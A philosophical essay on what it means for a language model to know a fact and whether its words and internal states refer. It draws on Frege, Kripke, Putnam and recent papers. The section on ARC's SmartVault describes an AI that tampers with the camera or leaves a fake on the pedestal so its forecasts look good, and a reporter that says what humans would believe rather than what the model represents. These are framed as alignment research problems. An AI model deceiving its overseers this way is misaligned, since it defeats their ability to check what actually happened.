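# Reference and Opaque Contexts in Eliciting What a Language Model Knows

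## What it means to say that a model knows a fact

People who build and study AI models often say that a model knows something, such as the capital of France, the rules of chess, or that somebody has tampered with a camera. The claim "the model knows that the diamond has been stolen" raises three questions. Does the model have a belief, or does it only produce the output that a believer would? If it has a belief, is that belief about this particular diamond, any bright object on a pedestal, or nothing outside the computer? And under which description does the model represent the theft? A guard thinks "the diamond is in the thief's bag". A machine that tracks positions in space might represent the same event as a change in what occupies certain coordinates, with nothing inside it that corresponds to the word "thief".

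A belief is about whatever it refers to, where reference is the relation between a word or mental state and the thing it stands for. A model's belief could refer to this diamond even if the model represents the diamond in a way that no guard would recognise.

### Stored beliefs and active judgements

A language model is a program that developers train, mostly on text, to predict what comes next. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) illustrate this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The model splits the phrase into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists, adding information from earlier tokens to each one. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "Angels". Training sets the model's weights, which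 are numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers its layers compute while the model processes a particular text.

A model could hold a belief in its weights or in its activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies an old distinction between dispositional and occurrent beliefs. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and philosophers call such a stored belief dispositional. When the same person is awake and actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgement is occurrent. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode the stored beliefs and the activations would encode the active judgements. The weights could hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but if training ended months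 ago, the model can know about last night's theft only through an active state that arises from its recent input.

The distinction matters to one argument that models have no beliefs. On this argument, a believer must be able to change its mind in response to strong counter-evidence, but a model's weights don't change while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that the model's activations do change in response to evidence in the prompt. A model could therefore have active beliefs even if nothing in its weights counts as a belief.

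One can partly test whether those active states deserve the word "belief". In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number, read as a degree of belief, could predict many different answers from the same model. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case, they gave each model 16 prompts. Some asked for a likelihood, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker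 models.

So the word "belief" is useful for predicting what a strong model will do, at least in decisions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder claim only this, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their numbers and still deny that the model believes anything. The test also does not address what the belief is about. The experimenters wrote the prompts, so they supplied the descriptions ("the werewolf", "kidney disease") under which the model had to answer.

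They also examined whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single run of it. They had a model reason about a case, asked it several times for a probability, then repeated the process with new reasoning about the same case. In the two models they tried, the reasoning that preceded the question typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Two runs of one model can therefore hold different active beliefs even though they share every weight. Evidence from one run usually helped an observer predict another, though less well than evidence from the run itself.

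### Knowing and believing truly

Knowledge requires more than a true belief. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) retells a standard case. John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing in the field out of his sight. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right by luck, so we would hesitate to say that he knows. Philosophers disagree about what more is needed to rule out such luck. Some require a better kind of justification, some require that the belief come from a habit of aiming at the truth, and a few think that true belief is enough if it coheres with everything else the person believes.

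Engineers often use a much weaker standard. A common test gives the model a sentence with a gap, "The capital of Germany is __", and counts it as knowing the fact if it fills in "Berlin". A model can pass this test and then answer "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Fierro and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on a small example. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. If knowledge requires coherence, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, because two of its other answers together imply the opposite. It does know this if knowledge requires only a belief that leads to correct predictions most of the time. Llama 3 is now an old model, but testing a better one would not settle which definition to use.

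There is a decent reason for the low bar, which is that engineers need a quantity they can compute. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models in the literature and proposed one. Take a question, list the wordings of the correct answer and a range of plausible wrong answers, and use some signal from the model to give each a score. Then, for that question,

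knowledge = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all correct–incorrect pairs)

and the model's knowledge of the fact is the average over different phrasings of the question. With two wordings of the right answer and three wrong answers there are six pairs. A model that ranks five of them properly gets 5/6, and only a score of 1 counts as perfect knowledge. Nothing in the formula mentions justification or luck. *Beyond Questions* (2026) likewise restricts the word to what an observer can see in a model's output, and notes that the field has yet to agree on a practical definition.

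Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether language models know anything in practice. Of the philosophers, 54 per cent said no and 11 per cent said yes, compared with 31 per cent and 34 per cent of the computer scientists. Fierro and colleagues think the two groups disagree at least partly because they define knowledge slightly differently.

The formula from Gekhman and colleagues also counts "NYC" and "New York City" as the same answer, so a model has perfect knowledge of where the Empire State Building is only if it ranks both above every wrong city. This seems harmless here, but philosophers of language have argued for more than a century over whether two names for the same thing can always be treated as equivalent.

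### Two names for one thing

"NYC" and "New York City" are co-referring names, which are different names or descriptions that stand for the same thing. The German logician Gottlob Frege posed a puzzle about such names in 1892. The planet Venus shines before sunrise at some times of year and after sunset at others, and people named it both the morning star and the evening star. If a name contributed only its reference, "The morning star is the evening star" would be as uninformative as "The morning star is the morning star". Yet the first sentence states a discovery in astronomy, while the second is trivial. Frege concluded that a name also carries a mode of presentation, a way in which a thinker represents the thing, such as the bright object before dawn rather than the one after dusk.

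In most sentences the difference does no damage, and a rule of classical logic allows the swap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* gives it in this form: from *t*₁ = *t*₂ and φ(*t*₁), infer φ(*t*₂). Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are names and φ(*t*₁) is a sentence that contains the first of them. Istanbul is Constantinople; Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia; so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. The inference is plainly valid. Now treat the Superman comics as true and apply the same rule to the reporter Lois Lane, who has no idea that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman:

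- Superman is Clark Kent.
- Lois believes Superman can fly.
- Therefore Lois believes Clark Kent can fly.

Both premises are true and the conclusion looks false. Lois does not know the first premise, which explains why she never draws the conclusion, but the rule requires only that the two names refer to the same man, and they do. Philosophers call the position after "believes" or "knows" an opaque context, a part of a sentence where swapping co-referring names can change the truth value.

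Frege's answer was that names refer to something different in such a position. After "Lois believes that", the name "Superman" stands for Lois's way of representing the man and "Clark Kent" stands for another way, so the two names no longer co-refer and the rule does not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives a difficult case for this view. Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." The word "I" does not indicate how Alice represents him, yet the report can be true. Some philosophers go further and deny that the swap ever fails. They hold that Lois does believe that Clark Kent can fly, even though she would not put it that way.

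One can make sense of both reactions if belief reports are ambiguous. On the de dicto reading, the description in the report is part of what the subject believes. On the de re reading, the report says of a particular thing that the subject believes something about it, however the subject represents it. De dicto, Lois does not believe that Clark Kent can fly. De re, she does, since Clark Kent is the man she has watched in the air. (The readings also differ in logical form.)

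Reports about models have the same ambiguity. Suppose a model tracks "the item that left the pedestal at 2.14" but has no state that marks the item as a diamond. An operator who knows what stood on the pedestal might say, "The model knows the diamond has gone." This is true if the operator means only that the model knows the item has gone, but false if the operator means that the model also identifies the item as the diamond.

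### The vault

The diamond example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on aligning powerful AI systems with what people want. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system operates the actuators. Its central part is the predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next from what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecasts look good, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts they would approve of.

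But some action sequences end with a fake on the pedestal or a doctored camera. The diamond is gone, but the forecast video looks perfect. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have forecast what the camera would show once the camera stopped showing the room. They are right to keep the quotation marks around "knows". The argument is good evidence that the predictor carries information about the tampering when the forecast depends on the details of how the thief did it. It is weaker if the predictor could make the forecast from a crude regularity, such as that the picture never changes after certain actions. The argument doesn't show how the predictor represents a theft in either case.

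Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally but that its ordinary output does not reveal. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a model to report it. The SmartVault's predictor produces video, but language models raise the same problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model asked about its beliefs can answer in a way that accords with its training without consulting its internal state. This is one reason researchers try to read activations directly with probes, which are small classifiers trained for the purpose.

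ARC's starting proposal is to add a reporter, which is a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation. The reporter answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. But two different reporters would do perfectly on those cases. A direct translator answers according to what the predictor internally represents. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer. As long as the people make no mistakes, the two give identical answers throughout training. If a theft is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The worry is that training may produce the human simulator.

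Even the direct translator has to match the predictor's picture of the world to the human's. Christiano and colleagues suppose, for simplicity, that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The human's net has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor's net has a variable for every position (*x*, *y*, *z*), and its value is whatever is at that position. To translate, the reporter searches the positions for the diamond and answers with the human's option that covers that position. ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for the general task of finding which parts of a model's picture of the world correspond to the things people talk about.

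The translation is easy in this example only because whoever writes it already knows two things. The first, a question of reference, is which value at a position stands for the diamond and not for a good fake or for whatever makes the camera image sparkle. The second is which positions count as being inside a robber's pack, a description that need not appear anywhere in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call facts of this sort "pretty straightforward" because people understand what it means for a camera to show what is really in the room. That is fair as a remark about the human's words, but it does not settle whether the predictor's states refer to the same things. A reporter has to get this right before it can put anything into human words. When it then reports that the diamond is in a robber's pack, its answer may be true of the predictor de re and false de dicto.

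In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis set himself a similar task, which Chalmers takes as a model for interpreting AI systems. Lewis imagined working out the beliefs of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. He wanted each belief expressed both in Karl's language and in ours. ARC's reporter would supply only the version in our language. Chalmers allows that some of what a system represents may not be expressible in its own language or ours.

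## Philosophical arguments over whether a text-trained model's words refer

Lewis could assume that Karl's beliefs were about the things around him, because Karl had spent his life among them. A model trained only on text has had no direct contact with diamonds, and some researchers conclude from this that nothing in its output could be about diamonds.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument of this kind in 2020, using a story about an octopus. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells it. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself.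 Its replies may fit the conversation well, but it has no way to learn that "coconut" has anything to do with coconuts.

A language model seems to be in the same position. It receives only form, that is, strings of symbols and the patterns among them. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. Speakers often intend to communicate something about the world, so a learner with no access to the world cannot work out what they intend, however much text it receives.

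In the original story, Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never perceived the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this part, since language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The prediction was wrong about models, but the argument can still be made without it. If patterns in text are enough to produce good answers, then good answers are not evidence that the octopus means anything. But the argument now depends heavily on whether one shares the intuition about the octopus.

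### Words, speakers and internal states

When a model outputs the word "diamond", the word might refer to diamonds, or the model might refer to diamonds by using the word, as a speaker does. A state inside the model might also refer to diamonds, whatever the model outputs. A word and its speaker can refer to different things even when the speaker is human. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives the example of a neighbour who says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a wolfhound. Her word refers to deerhounds, but she refers to the wolfhound.

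Bender and Koller mainly asked whether a system could learn meanings from form. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) ask only whether the words refer, not whether the model refers by using them. Coelho Mollo and Millière start from the model's internal states, and a claim that a model knows something depends mostly on those states. The words still matter, because a reporter that answers in English is of little use unless its words refer to the same things as ours.

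### How a name reaches someone who knows nothing

Mandelkern and Linzen begin with an idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a friend taking a logic class, texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke's word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano.

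What Luke knows doesn't explain the difference. Suppose the only sentence he has ever read about Peano is this false one. His only substantial belief about the man he calls "Peano" is then true of Gödel and false of Peano. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's message would be about Gödel, and it would be true. But the message is false, so his word must get its reference in some other way.

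Saul Kripke, in lectures published in 1980, proposed that a name gets its reference through a chain of speakers. Someone introduces a name for a person, and others pass the name on to people who may know almost nothing about its bearer. Luke is at the end of a chain that leads back to Peano. Kripke's proposal is a form of externalism, the view that what a word or thought refers to depends partly on its history and surroundings, and not only on what is in the head or the network. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply externalism to AI and conclude that how a neural network computes with a symbol does not determine what the symbol refers to.

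Putnam extended the point from names to kinds of stuff. He imagined a Twin Earth whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because each community used it for the liquid in its own rivers. Deference to experts can also fix what a word refers to. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false.

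A model trained on the sentence that Luke read might output the same falsehood about Peano. The sceptic objects that the model had access only to form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke, too, received only a string of letters. His word referred to Peano because other people had used it to refer to Peano, even though Luke knew nothing of that history. Training text has the same kind of history, so the model's word refers too if the model continues the chain of use in the right way, as a member of the speech community would. Mandelkern and Linzen think that current models look closer to Luke than to the ants, because the models converse in fairly ordinary ways, but do not claim to have proved it.

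They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most of us would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The example is persuasive against the idea that reference requires sensory contact, but it is weaker support for reference in models, because Izzy is human and we may be crediting him with intentions that a model lacks.

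### Whether history is enough

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that history alone does not fix what a word refers to. History can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there was no XYZ around. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since every sample called "water" also contained oxygen. Ostertag considers a repair in which ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use the word only for pure samples. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, and even in the laboratory what counts as water varies with the experiment. Picking out the right uses would require appealing to the beliefs and powers of discrimination that history was supposed to replace.

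This is a good objection to the view that history fully explains reference, but it is weaker against the claim about models. People have somehow settled that "water" does not refer to oxygen, and a model trained on their text might inherit that result.

Kripke held, however, that someone who picks up a name inherits its reference only if they intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. If you hear of Napoleon and give the name to your pet aardvark, your word refers to the aardvark, even though its history leads back to the emperor. Ostertag concludes that intentions are an essential part of what gives names their reference. He accepts that a model's words could refer if models had such intentions or if reference did not require them, but he doubts that either is true.

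*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that meaningful words require certain intentions and that models lack them, so models' words mean nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen respond that the required intention is only an implicit one, to use a word as one's community does. If it were an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, Luke would refer to Gödel. Nor can it require reflection on language, because small children refer to things without such reflection. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have this implicit intention, and ask only that critics not require more of models than of children.

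In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that their words refer anyway. He thinks reference requires some mechanism that keeps later uses of a name consistent with earlier ones. In people this mechanism is an intention, and in a model it is the design, because developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training texts.

Green objects to that phrase because models build lists of numbers from statistics about word use, and nobody has shown that people learn words that way. The training text may also include someone apologising, or describing a beach ball in front of them as red, and a model that works only with text cannot describe the ball in the way a sighted person does. He adds that if a speaker told us she had no intention of referring to anyone by "Obama", we would doubt that she was referring to the former president.

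Koch could drop the phrase and keep most of his argument. A chemist and a toddler use the word "water" very differently but still refer to the same stuff. Koch needs the reference to stay the same, and Green allows that "largely the same way" might be enough. But Koch still has to give a reason to think that training preserves reference, and not just patterns in which words appear together.

Green agrees with Koch that the words refer, but offers a simpler argument. Someone who knows no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka" ("the dog barks") with some sensitivity to its grammar, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Philosophers call this a phatic act. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words keep their ordinary meanings. His argument also covers words such as "every" and "if", which nobody introduced by naming anything. But grammar alone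 cannot make "mbwa" a word for dogs. The sentence belongs to Swahili because of how Swahili speakers have used it, so Green's argument seems to depend on the history of the words' use as well.

Training text also mixes many histories of word use. "Aristotle" may refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate, and Green accepts that if the context does not settle which man a model's word refers to, there may be no fact about it. In the 2023 draft of their paper, Mandelkern and Linzen allowed that models may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make their words' reference quite indeterminate. They thought the same was true of people, on a smaller scale.

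### The internalist objection

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the assumption behind these arguments that words refer. They are internalists, meaning that they explain meaning by what goes on in the mind (philosophers sometimes call this narrow content). On their view, people use words to refer, but the words themselves do not refer to anything. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader exactly the same kind of data, and the difference is that the reader suspects somebody meant something by the message.

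They also complain that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only proper names and words for natural kinds. It is hard to say what object a chain for "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. Words like "here", "now" and "us" depend on the speaker's situation, and it isn't clear where a language model is.

The complaint about scope is fair, and it matters for the vault, since what "this diamond" refers to also depends on the speaker's situation. The claim that words never refer is harder to accept. If everyone who read Luke's message shared his mistake about Peano, the message would still be false, and nothing in the readers' minds would make it false. Baggio and Murphy themselves want to be able to call a sentence such as "Peano taught in Bologna" false when a model produces it, without leaving the verdict to competing interpretations. They also suggest that the characters a model plays might count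 as members of a linguistic community. For names, at least, this comes close to what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted.

### A name that nobody had used

If a model's words inherit their reference from training text, a newly invented name should refer to nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this the novel reference problem.

Lederman and Mahowald first defend the idea that a model resembles a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people wrote and has no beliefs or intentions. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the copied word "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet, because the author's word did. New sentences can get their meaning in a similar way. A program that swaps names might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". Nobody wrote the second sentence, but it is meaningful, though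 false, because its words and structure come from sentences people did write. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models do something comparable on a larger scale. Whether a model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which of the two it learned from.

Then they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but no training text used it for him. They also describe a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it.

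They look for human intentions that could supply the missing reference:

- The people who gave feedback during fine-tuning had intentions, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such feedback could do the task nearly as well.
- A thermometer's maker can intend its readings to refer to temperatures that nobody has ever thought about. But if one team built a model to score sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd for the new names to refer only in the chatbot's output.
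- The user may intend the new name to refer to someone. But a random process could produce the same prompt.
- Readers may give the name its reference when they interpret it. This is the most promising option for the library view, but it threatens to give meaning to too much. If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before wet weather, people could learn from it, yet the frog would not be speaking English.

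On the standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending to refer to something with it. If models have intentions, they can introduce names in the same way. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take the examples as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They have in mind an undemanding notion of these, based on interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour accurately, applies in many circumstances and is easy to use. The system need not be conscious or contain anything that corresponds to a particular belief. An interpretationist could cite the predictions that Smolin and Wilder made from a single degree of belief. A sceptic who accepts those results but denies that the model has beliefs would have to reject interpretationism.

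The Starlight example does not clearly show that the model's new name refers to Robespierre. Luke's case separates reference from fit because his beliefs fit someone other than the man he refers to. But the description of Marion Starlight fits Robespierre well enough for any reader to identify him, so we cannot tell whether the model gave him the name or readers apply it to whoever matches the description. A description with serious errors would be better evidence if the model kept using the name for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald also acknowledge that one can keep the library view and deny that the new name refers.

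### Grounding a model's internal states

Grounding is whatever connection to the world gives words or internal states their reference. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neural networks face the same difficulty with vectors, or lists of numbers, in place of symbols, and they call this the vector grounding problem. Linking a word to other words, to a database or to a stored image does not solve it, because each link only connects one representation to another.

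Their solution draws on theories of how brain states come to represent things. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. The state must also have the function of carrying it, because a representation can be wrong, and a state can be wrong only if it is supposed to do something. Functions come from selection, so hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it, so they are in error when an illusion activates them.

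The information condition for reference is the easier one for a text-trained model to meet, because people write about the world and their text carries information about it. Most of us know of enriched uranium only through what others have said or written, and our thoughts are still about uranium. The function condition is harder to meet, because a model in pre-training succeeds when it predicts the next token, which is just another piece of text.

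Their first route to a worldly function is preference fine-tuning. After pre-training, developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. If the judges care only about factual accuracy, training favours internal states that help the model get the facts right, and those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. They keep that function even when the model makes mistakes, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

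The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model has content. Lederman and Mahowald similarly point out that models without this training produce text that seems just as meaningful. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to Grindrod, rightly, it seems, that impressive output and meaningful internal states are separate matters, since quite simple organisms have meaningful states.

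A worse problem is that judges reward the answers they believe to be accurate. As with ARC's human simulator, the selection history therefore does not settle whether the internal states have the function of tracking the facts or the judges' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention worries about the determinacy of content only in a footnote, where they dismiss them as metaphysical and misguided. But whether the states track facts or opinions matters in practice to someone who needs to know whether the diamond is still there.

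Their second route, which they present more tentatively, needs only pre-training. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. The best example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from Othello games. Researchers found directions in its activations that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they altered the activations to flip a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, which shows that this encoding helps cause the predictions.

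Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains. Othello has exact rules, and a list of moves determines the position of the pieces, whereas a written account of a burglary does not determine where the diamond is.

Suppose somebody sets a new model's weights at random and they happen to match a trained model's exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's states refer, because functions depend on history. A probe reads only activations, so it would give identical results for both models. If they are right, a probe cannot establish by itself that a state refers to anything, because one also needs to know how the model came to have that state.

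### Images, tools and the results of actions

The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had only the signals on a cable. In 2026, leading systems also take images as input, run code, browse the web and learn partly from whether their actions succeeded. Bender and Koller's argument was about learning from form alone, so it does not apply directly to these systems. It doesn't follow that just any contact with the world is enough for a system's words to refer.

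Coelho Mollo and Millière's comparison of earlier systems gives a way to tell whether a model's internal states are grounded in the world. They doubt that learning to match images with captions grounds CLIP's states, because training rewarded only the match. SayCan used a language model to break an instruction into steps for a robot, but its developers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body added nothing to the model's grounding. RT-2's developers took a model that already handled images and text and trained it to produce robot actions that achieved physical goals, which probably did give its states new functions tied to the world. On this view, grounding depends on whether success in the world shaped the internal states, and images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

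By that standard, training on the results of actions can give a model's states a new function, while a tool whose result only appears in the prompt just gives the model new information. Such training also makes the model less dependent on human opinion, since code runs or crashes regardless of what a judge thinks of it. But developers still have to measure success somehow, and if the reward for guarding a vault depends on the camera picture, training will favour states that track the picture.

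For externalists in Kripke's tradition, cameras and messages from the operator matter because they can connect the model to things that no name in its training text leads to, such as an unnamed diamond that somebody put in a vault last week. Luke, by contrast, could refer to Peano because a name had reached him. Koch notes that a chatbot could in principle inherit a name's reference from a user, though usually only for the length of the conversation.

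### This diamond

Suppose that a model trained only on text guards the vault, receives only a text log, and outputs "The diamond has gone". Bender and Koller's argument implies that the operators supply the meaning when they read the sentence. Baggio and Murphy would say much the same even if the model had a camera. On either view, "the model knows that the diamond has gone" is at best shorthand for what people can learn from its output.

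The arguments of Mandelkern and Linzen, of Koch, and of Green give the operators a reason to treat the sentence as true or false of this diamond, as long as something in the log or the camera feed connects the phrase to it. Ostertag would first require evidence of the right intentions. None of these four arguments shows that the model has a belief.

An interpretationist would ascribe to the model a belief about this diamond if doing so predicted what the model did next, such as locking the exits and telling the insurers which stone to look for. This would be a de re belief even if the model had no internal state that marked the stone as a diamond, so a probe that failed to find such a state would not refute the ascription.

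Coelho Mollo and Millière would look at how training produced the internal state. If training favoured the state because it varied with the position of diamonds, the state is about diamonds and can misrepresent where this one is. If training instead favoured it because it varied with the camera picture, the state is about the picture and can be accurate even when the diamond has been stolen. The diamond and the picture nearly always changed together during training, so the record of successes may fit both interpretations equally well. Logicians have shown that the same problem can affect a whole language, because its words can be assigned different referents while every true sentence stays true.

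## Formal arguments that true sentences do not fix what words refer to

In 1960, the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider had translated before. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead stand for attached rabbit parts, or for brief stages in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its current stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the last one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could translate it in a way that fits parts or stages. Everything speakers say and do therefore fits several accounts of what their words stand for, which Quine called the inscrutability of reference.

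According to Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Quine's favourite argument is a more general one. It uses a proxy function, an explicit rule that gives every object its own proxy. In an example from the teaching handout *Ontological relativity II* (2019), each object's proxy is the rest of the world. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to whatever is left of the world when one takes away a tall thing, so "Harry is tall" is still true.

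### Three objects and six schemes

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, describes a similar case, in which "cat" refers to dogs, "dog" refers to cats, and all other words change reference as needed to keep the same sentences true. One can check this in a world with only three objects: a diamond, an egg and a key. The diamond and the key are in a vault, and the egg is not. The language has a name for each object and one predicate, "is in the vault". The predicate's extension is the set of things it applies to.

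Now we permute the objects by replacing the diamond with the egg, the egg with the key, and the key with the diamond. We make the same replacements in the predicate's extension.

| Expression | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the egg |
| "the egg" | the egg | the key |
| "the key" | the key | the diamond |
| "is in the vault" | the diamond and the key | the egg and the diamond |
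| "The diamond is in the vault" | true | true |
| "The egg is in the vault" | false | false |
| "The key is in the vault" | true | true |

The proof for larger languages is short. Let π be the permutation, *I*(*a*) the object that the name *a* refers to, and *I*(*P*) the extension of the predicate *P*. The new interpretation *I*\* assigns π(*I*(*a*)) to the name, and its extension for *P* contains π(*x*) for every *x* in *I*(*P*). Because π never sends two objects to the same place,

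*I*(*a*) is in *I*(*P*) if and only if *I*\*(*a*) is in *I*\*(*P*).

So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep theirs too, because their truth depends only on whether their parts are true. So do sentences with "every" and "some", because π rearranges the objects without leaving any out.

The first name can refer to any of three objects, which leaves two for the second name and one for the third. That makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 reference schemes, including the intended one. With *n* named objects there are *n*! (*n* factorial) schemes, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty objects.

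The theorem has four conditions. The permutation must map the objects one-to-one onto the same set of objects. All names and predicates must be reinterpreted together under this permutation, including predicates for relations such as "is heavier than", where it applies to both objects in each pair. The logical words must keep their meanings. The truth of a sentence must depend only on what its names refer to and what its predicates apply to, so the simple version does not cover opaque contexts.

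Changing the world need not expose the permuted scheme. Suppose a thief takes the diamond, leaving only the key in the vault. If the permuted predicate applies to whatever the permutation substitutes for a thing in the vault, it now applies only to the diamond. "The diamond is in the vault" is still about the egg, and it becomes false, as it does on the intended interpretation. In 1981 Putnam gave a general construction of this kind. In his example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in any world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. The words refer to other things in other worlds, so that "A cat is on a mat" is true in the same possible worlds as before.

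### From the theorem to indeterminate reference

Nobody disputes the theorem, but concluding from it that words lack determinate reference requires another premise, that only the truth of what people say fixes reference. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this premise global descriptivism. The local version is fairly harmless because it relies on words that already refer. When a detective says that Jack the Ripper committed certain murders, the name refers to whoever committed them, because words such as "murder" already have their reference. Global descriptivism treats the whole vocabulary this way at once, so no words have an earlier reference to build on.

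On that premise, Putnam could make even false theories true. Suppose somebody believes that the diamond and the egg are in the vault and the key is not, when in fact the key is there and the egg is not. The belief comes out true if "the egg" refers to the key and "the key" refers to the egg. Lewis states the general result as "(almost) any world can satisfy (almost) any theory". The theory must be consistent, and the world must contain enough things. If a theory implies that there are four objects in the vault, no interpretation makes it true of our three-object world. Putnam relied on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which implies that any infinite world is large enough for a theory of the kind he considered.

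Putnam also showed that even if observational words apply correctly to everything people can observe, what theoretical words refer to can still vary. If people can observe only their own sensations, then even what "cat" and "dog" refer to can vary. Similarly, if a vault system receives only camera frames, one could fix the correct description of every frame and still change what "the diamond" refers to.

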